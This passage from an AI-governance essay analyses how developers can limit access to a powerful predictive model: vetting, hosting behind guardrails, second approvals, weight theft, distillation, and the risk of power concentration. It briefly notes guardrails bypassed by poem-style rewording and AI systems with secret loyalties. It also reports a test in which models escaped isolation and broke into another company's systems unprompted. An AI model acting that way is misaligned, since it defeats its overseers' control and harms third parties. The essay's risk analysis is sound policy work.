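Developers can't safely learn q by releasing a predictor and waiting, so they have to limit access before they know how dangerous the predictor is. They can release it to fewer organisations, which lowers N, or vet those organisations, which lowers the average q. If they host the predictor behind a guardrail, organisations that would have been operators become users. They can also require a second person to approve dangerous actions, so that no operator can act alone.

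### Structured access

Most current schemes are based on an idea from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). A model is both a tool and information that people can copy, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

Developers had previously asked which parts of their work to publish. Shevlane argues that this question has no good answer for software with both good and bad uses, because withholding enough information to prevent the bad uses also prevents the good ones. Researchers at Microsoft, for example, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT might produce offensive text, so they published the model without the code that generates its replies. The model was useless without such code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot.

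Structured access needs controls on who may use a model and for what, and controls that stop people from modifying or copying the model to escape those rules. Both are much easier to enforce when the model runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can monitor use, block users and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. Shevlane's early example is OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which outsiders could use only through the company's interface.

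Suppose 10,000 organisations want a predictor, and each would have a q of 1 in 100,000 with unguarded access:

| What the developer does | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Gives all 10,000 a copy | 9.5% |
| Gives only 1,000 a copy | 1.0% |
| Gives all 10,000 a copy after vetting that halves the average q | 4.9% |
| Hosts one copy for all 10,000, with a guardrail that stops 99% of misuse | 0.1% |

Hosting looks best here, but the assumption that guardrails stop 99% of misuse may be optimistic. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes guardrails on hosted models as modestly effective and part of an arms race with people who try to get round them. Researchers have got past some guardrails by rewriting a request as a poem. If a guardrail stops only 80% of misuse, the total risk is 2%, which is higher than if 1,000 organisations had their own copies. Failures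 may also be linked, because one trick can work for every user. If there is a 5% chance that someone finds and spreads a trick that completely defeats the 99% guardrail, the total risk rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%.

Companies already combine these measures for models that are good at hacking. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI added two tiers of access for defensive work and a specialised model only for approved users. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI's next such model, announced in November, has stricter guardrails, and that OpenAI said it had trained the model to be more cautious about users' intentions. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its general models block most cybersecurity work, but vetted professionals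 can apply for access with less blocking.

Loosening the guardrail for vetted people makes safety depend heavily on the vetting. Suppose the ordinary guardrail stops 99% of misuse and the looser one stops 50%. If vetting rejects nine out of ten malicious applicants, a malicious applicant has a 5% chance of being accepted and then getting past the looser guardrail, compared with a 1% chance of getting past the ordinary one for a malicious person who never applied. Vetting would have to reject 98% of malicious applicants to make the two chances equal.

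Governments have also started to decide who gets access. The US order in June barred foreign users from Anthropic's best models. A White House "trusted partner" programme lets chosen companies use the most advanced models before public release, though The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes confusion about the programme.

### Requiring a second approval

Vetting does little about well-meaning operators who make mistakes, but a second approval can help. In the earlier example with V* = −1, each operator mistook the harmful action for a good one with probability p = 15.9%, and at least one of twenty acted 97% of the time. Now suppose each needs the approval of a separate, independent reviewer who errs just as often. An operator goes ahead only if both are wrong, so the chance that someone acts is:

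1 − (1 − 0.159²)^20 = 40%

More approvals reduce this further, but they also block more good projects. In the last column of this table, a single operator proposes a good action with V* = 1:

| Approvals needed, including the operator's own | Harmful action goes ahead, 20 operators | Harmful action goes ahead, 1,000 operators | Good action does not go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | almost 100% | 16% |
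| 2 | 40% | almost 100% | 29% |
| 3 | 8% | 98% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10% | 58% |

With a thousand operators, even requiring three approvals does almost nothing to prevent this action. A single shared reviewer again works better than separate ones. With a shared reviewer and twenty operators, the harmful action goes ahead 15% of the time.

The reviewer's errors also have to be independent of the operator's. If the reviewer is a colleague who has seen the same evidence, their errors might have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that at least one of twenty such pairs goes ahead is then a little over 70%, compared with 40% if their errors were independent. A reviewer who relies on another copy of the same predictor has the same problem.

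Requiring a second approval can also stop malicious people, since they have to deceive or recruit someone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, recommend similar rules inside AI companies, such as having different teams handle different stages of training and having a second person review any code that might give a model a hidden loyalty. They acknowledge that two people could still conspire. If one employee in 1,000 would join a plot and the company assigns reviewers at random, both people would be willing to plot in about one pair in a million. The protection is much weaker if employees can pick their own reviewers.

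An operator with its own copy of the predictor can ignore the rule, so someone else, such as the company hosting the predictor or a supplier, has to control a step the operator can't avoid. Some laboratories that make DNA to order already screen the orders, which works as a second approval even when the customer has a stolen copy of the predictor.

### Stolen copies

A thief who takes the predictor's parameters becomes an operator with unguarded access and can pass the copy on to others. Any organisation that holds the parameters could leak them. If ten companies each have a 2% chance of losing them in any year, the chance of at least one theft within five years is 64%.

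Outside checks can add to this risk. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts and identified seven security risks of letting independent evaluators study closed models, including theft, stolen login details and access that continues after it should have ended. Developers therefore hold back access, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. A predictor's developer would face the same choice, because outsiders can't properly test a guardrail without access to it.

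Thieves can sometimes copy a hosted model's abilities without its parameters, by asking it a very large number of questions and training their own model on the answers. This is called distillation. Rescorla notes that Anthropic accused Moonshot of doing this with over 3 million exchanges. For comparison, OpenAI was reportedly answering more than 2 billion queries a day in 2025. A host can limit how many questions each customer asks, but it will struggle to find a few million suspicious ones in that much traffic, especially if they come from many accounts.

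### The curse among developers

One developer's limits don't bind the others. Suppose ten developers can each build a powerful predictor and publish its parameters. Publication would be harmful, with V* = −2, so each developer has a 2.3% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. The chance that at least one publishes is 21%, and with fifty developers it is 68%. The unilateralist's curse therefore applies to developers as well as operators, and a single developer's mistake gives unguarded access to everyone with suitable hardware.

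A careful developer may also conclude that holding back is pointless because a rival will soon publish anyway. Every developer can reason this way, just as every laboratory can let its guardrail release an answer because it assumes the others will. But sometimes developers will be right that a rival is about to publish. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones. If a published predictor carried a 6% yearly risk of catastrophe, a four-month delay would still avoid about 2 percentage points of risk. The delay could reduce the risk further if people used the time to prepare.

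The developers could avoid the curse by deciding together. Shevlane suggests a central platform that hosts many developers' models and sets common standards for access. Davidson and colleagues cite the Quebec Agreement, under which the United States, Britain and Canada used a joint committee to manage the development of nuclear weapons. Either arrangement would fail if a capable developer stayed outside it and published its model.

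Publication is also permanent. Rescorla points out that methods for removing an open-weight model's refusals keep improving, so a model that seems safe when its developer publishes it may not stay safe. A developer that hosts a model can still publish it later, which is a good reason to host first when q is uncertain. But waiting helps only if the developer uses the time to test what people can do with the model without its safeguards.

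### The danger of too few operators

The strongest objection to restricting access is that it concentrates power. Even dictators currently need soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse an order. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this need and let a very small group, or one person, take over a state. They identify three ways this could happen:

- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them.
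- Someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to superhuman help with weapons, strategy, persuasion or hacking.

An honest predictor has no loyalties, so the first two dangers arise only if someone builds agents with it. The third applies directly. A president with sole access to the best predictor could get reliable answers about which generals would support a coup and which courts would resist it.

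Davidson and colleagues strongly advise against giving any single actor exclusive access to a dangerous ability. They think most AI abilities can safely be public, and they recommend rules for the others that depend on the ability. Help with political strategy should usually be widely available, so that nobody gains a large advantage. Hacking tools should go first to people who protect critical systems. Military abilities should not spread widely, and several government bodies should oversee them. These rules are hard to apply to a general-purpose predictor because it has all these abilities, and only the guardrail can separate them.

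A simple calculation shows why the safest number of operators may be neither very small nor very large. Suppose a sole operator would have a 5% chance of seizing power, and this risk falls in proportion to the number of operators because they can resist each other. Each operator also has the usual q of 1 in 100,000:

| Operators | Risk that one seizes power | Risk from other misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
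| 1 | 5% | 0.001% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 70 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The best number of operators here is about 70, but that result depends entirely on invented figures. The number of operators may also matter less than how independent they are, because seventy companies that all take orders from the same government would be a poor check on that government.

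### Who decides?

Limits on access also give power to whoever sets them, currently often a private company. In November 2026 OpenAI gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI, and NATO staff used it to build and deploy agents in an exercise, according to Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026). Countries outside the alliance had no vote on this, though many people would support it. Shevlane accepts that developers may make bad decisions about access, especially when they profit from selling it.

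Shevlane first replies that governments can set the rules, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. They could also require developers to let outside researchers study their models. This would make companies more accountable, but it helps less when the government itself is the danger. Davidson and colleagues list heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup.

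The second reply is that publishing a model doesn't necessarily spread power. Everyone can use the model as they like, but without any say in how others use it. People who already have power may also benefit most. Shevlane notes that an employee can't just start using AI surveillance on the boss. A forecasting tool might benefit people more equally than surveillance software, since an opposition party could use it to anticipate what the government will do. But the government would probably have better data and more money to act on the answers.

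### When does wider access help defenders?

Restrictions can also take a useful tool away from people who would use it to prevent harm. Anthropic says it is still working to reduce the number of legitimate requests its safeguards block. Rescorla notes that many small but widely used open-source projects have very little money for security. These projects may never apply for a special programme.

Whether wider access helps attackers or defenders more can depend on how much ability both sides already have. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model this for software. Suppose a program has K flaws, and attackers and defenders each find x of them at random. Defenders repair the flaws they find, so attackers can use only those the defenders missed:

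usable flaws = x × (1 − x / K)

With 100 flaws, attackers have 9 usable flaws if each side finds 10, and 25 if each side finds 50. The number falls back to 9 if each side finds 90, and to zero if each finds all 100. More investment by both sides therefore helps attackers at first, but later helps defenders.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are enough to produce this pattern. First, a fully defended point must be nearly safe from attack. Second, defenders must be able to cover every point if they invest enough. Third, attackers must be able to find gaps when defenders invest less. Fourth, getting through a single gap must affect the overall result, while an attack that fails everywhere must achieve almost nothing.

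The software model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently and that nobody adds new ones. If both sides use copies of the same predictor, they will probably find many of the same flaws. In the model this favours defenders, because attackers find fewer flaws that defenders have missed. In practice, who benefits depends on who looks first. Rescorla warns that attackers with similar tools may find a flaw and exploit it before defenders can distribute a repair. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used early access to Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, but most organisations don't get early access.

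Rescorla thinks AI currently favours attackers in cybersecurity and may for some time. In the longer term, AI might let defenders rewrite old software in safer programming languages. Developers recently used an Anthropic model to rewrite Bun, a widely used program, in one such language in less than two weeks. It isn't yet clear whether such rewrites make software more secure, because people can't carefully review that much new code.

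For other threats, defenders may never catch up. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example is a ship that fires missiles to intercept incoming ones. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of success and the ship has one for each attacking missile, an average of one missile gets through when ten are fired, and ten get through when a hundred are fired. The ship's defences can't cover the whole sky, so larger arsenals on both sides favour the attacker.

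Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Such attacks might be more like the missiles than the software. A vaccine for one disease doesn't repair a general weakness the way a software update does, and an attacker can choose another disease. Better ventilation and masks would protect against many airborne diseases at once, so defenders may be able to cover more of the possible attacks than this comparison suggests. But putting these protections in place everywhere would take years.

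### Preparing society for misuse

Some researchers think limits on access can't be the main protection. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect very capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Rescorla argues that sophisticated attackers will always be able to use open-weight models, so governments should concentrate on what attackers do next. For biological and chemical weapons, this means restricting ingredients, detecting suspicious orders and using ordinary police and intelligence work.

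Resilience works even against operators nobody knows about, which no limit on access does. Suppose 100,000 operators each have a q of 1 in 100,000, for a total risk of 63%. Defences that stop 90% of catastrophic attempts reduce the total to 9.5%, and defences that stop 99% reduce it to 1%, even if many of the operators have stolen copies. But the defences have to cover every kind of attack. If one attempt in ten faces no defence, the total risk stays at 9.5% or above, however good the other defences are.

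Supporters of restriction reply that some harms cannot be undone. Defenders can restore a hacked hospital's records from a backup, but they may be unable to reverse the spread of a gene drive or a new pandemic. Suppose wider access favours attackers for three years before it favours defenders, and the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is 5% in each of those years. The chance of a catastrophe before defenders gain the advantage is then about 14%.

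This reply is strongest when the predictor is far more capable than anything public. If open-weight models can already answer the same questions, restricting the predictor prevents little harm and mainly inconveniences defenders.

One compromise is to give defenders access first and widen it later. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI can give defenders a real but possibly temporary advantage. OpenAI has a commercial interest in supplying defenders, but Davidson and colleagues also recommend early access for people who protect critical systems. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, although they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

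This compromise depends on whether defenders can finish their work before similar models become public. A lead of four to seven months may be long enough to fix much of the most important software, if its users install the updates. It is probably too short to prepare a country for an unfamiliar disease. A developer that relies on early access would therefore need to restrict a predictor with strong biological abilities for much longer.

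### Is a predictor easier to restrict than an agent?

Some features of a non-agentic predictor should make it easier to restrict, most clearly its lack of any goal of escaping. OpenAI describes an internal test in which its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and, without being told to, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone hosting an agent therefore has to guard against the model itself as well as thieves and malicious customers, while the host of an honest predictor can concentrate on threats from people.

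A single probability from a predictor is also easier to check than a long series of emails and commands from an agent, and it contains less information for a rival who wants to copy the model through distillation. But a rival can ask for millions of probabilities, and precise numbers are useful training data, so the protection against copying may be small.

Other features make a predictor harder to control. When an agent runs on its host's servers, the host can often see what it does and stop it halfway through a task. A predictor's host sees only questions. The customer may spread these over several accounts and act on the answers weeks later in a private laboratory. In Shevlane's terms, the predictor is a tool but its answers are information, so closing a poisoner's account doesn't stop them from using what they have already learned about which method is most likely to work.

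Regulators may also be less willing to restrict a predictor, because they might see a system that only answers questions as a kind of encyclopedia.

Very little direct evidence shows which of these differences matters most. Shevlane's distinction between tools and information is the most relevant, but it was not designed to compare agents with predictors. A useful experiment would have testers attempt the same harmless stand-ins for dangerous projects, using either a hosted agent or a hosted predictor of similar ability. Both systems' guardrails would have to refuse the same share of legitimate requests, since a host can make any system safer by refusing more. The testers' success rates would show which system is easier to restrict when users access it through a host, but would not measure the risk from stolen copies.
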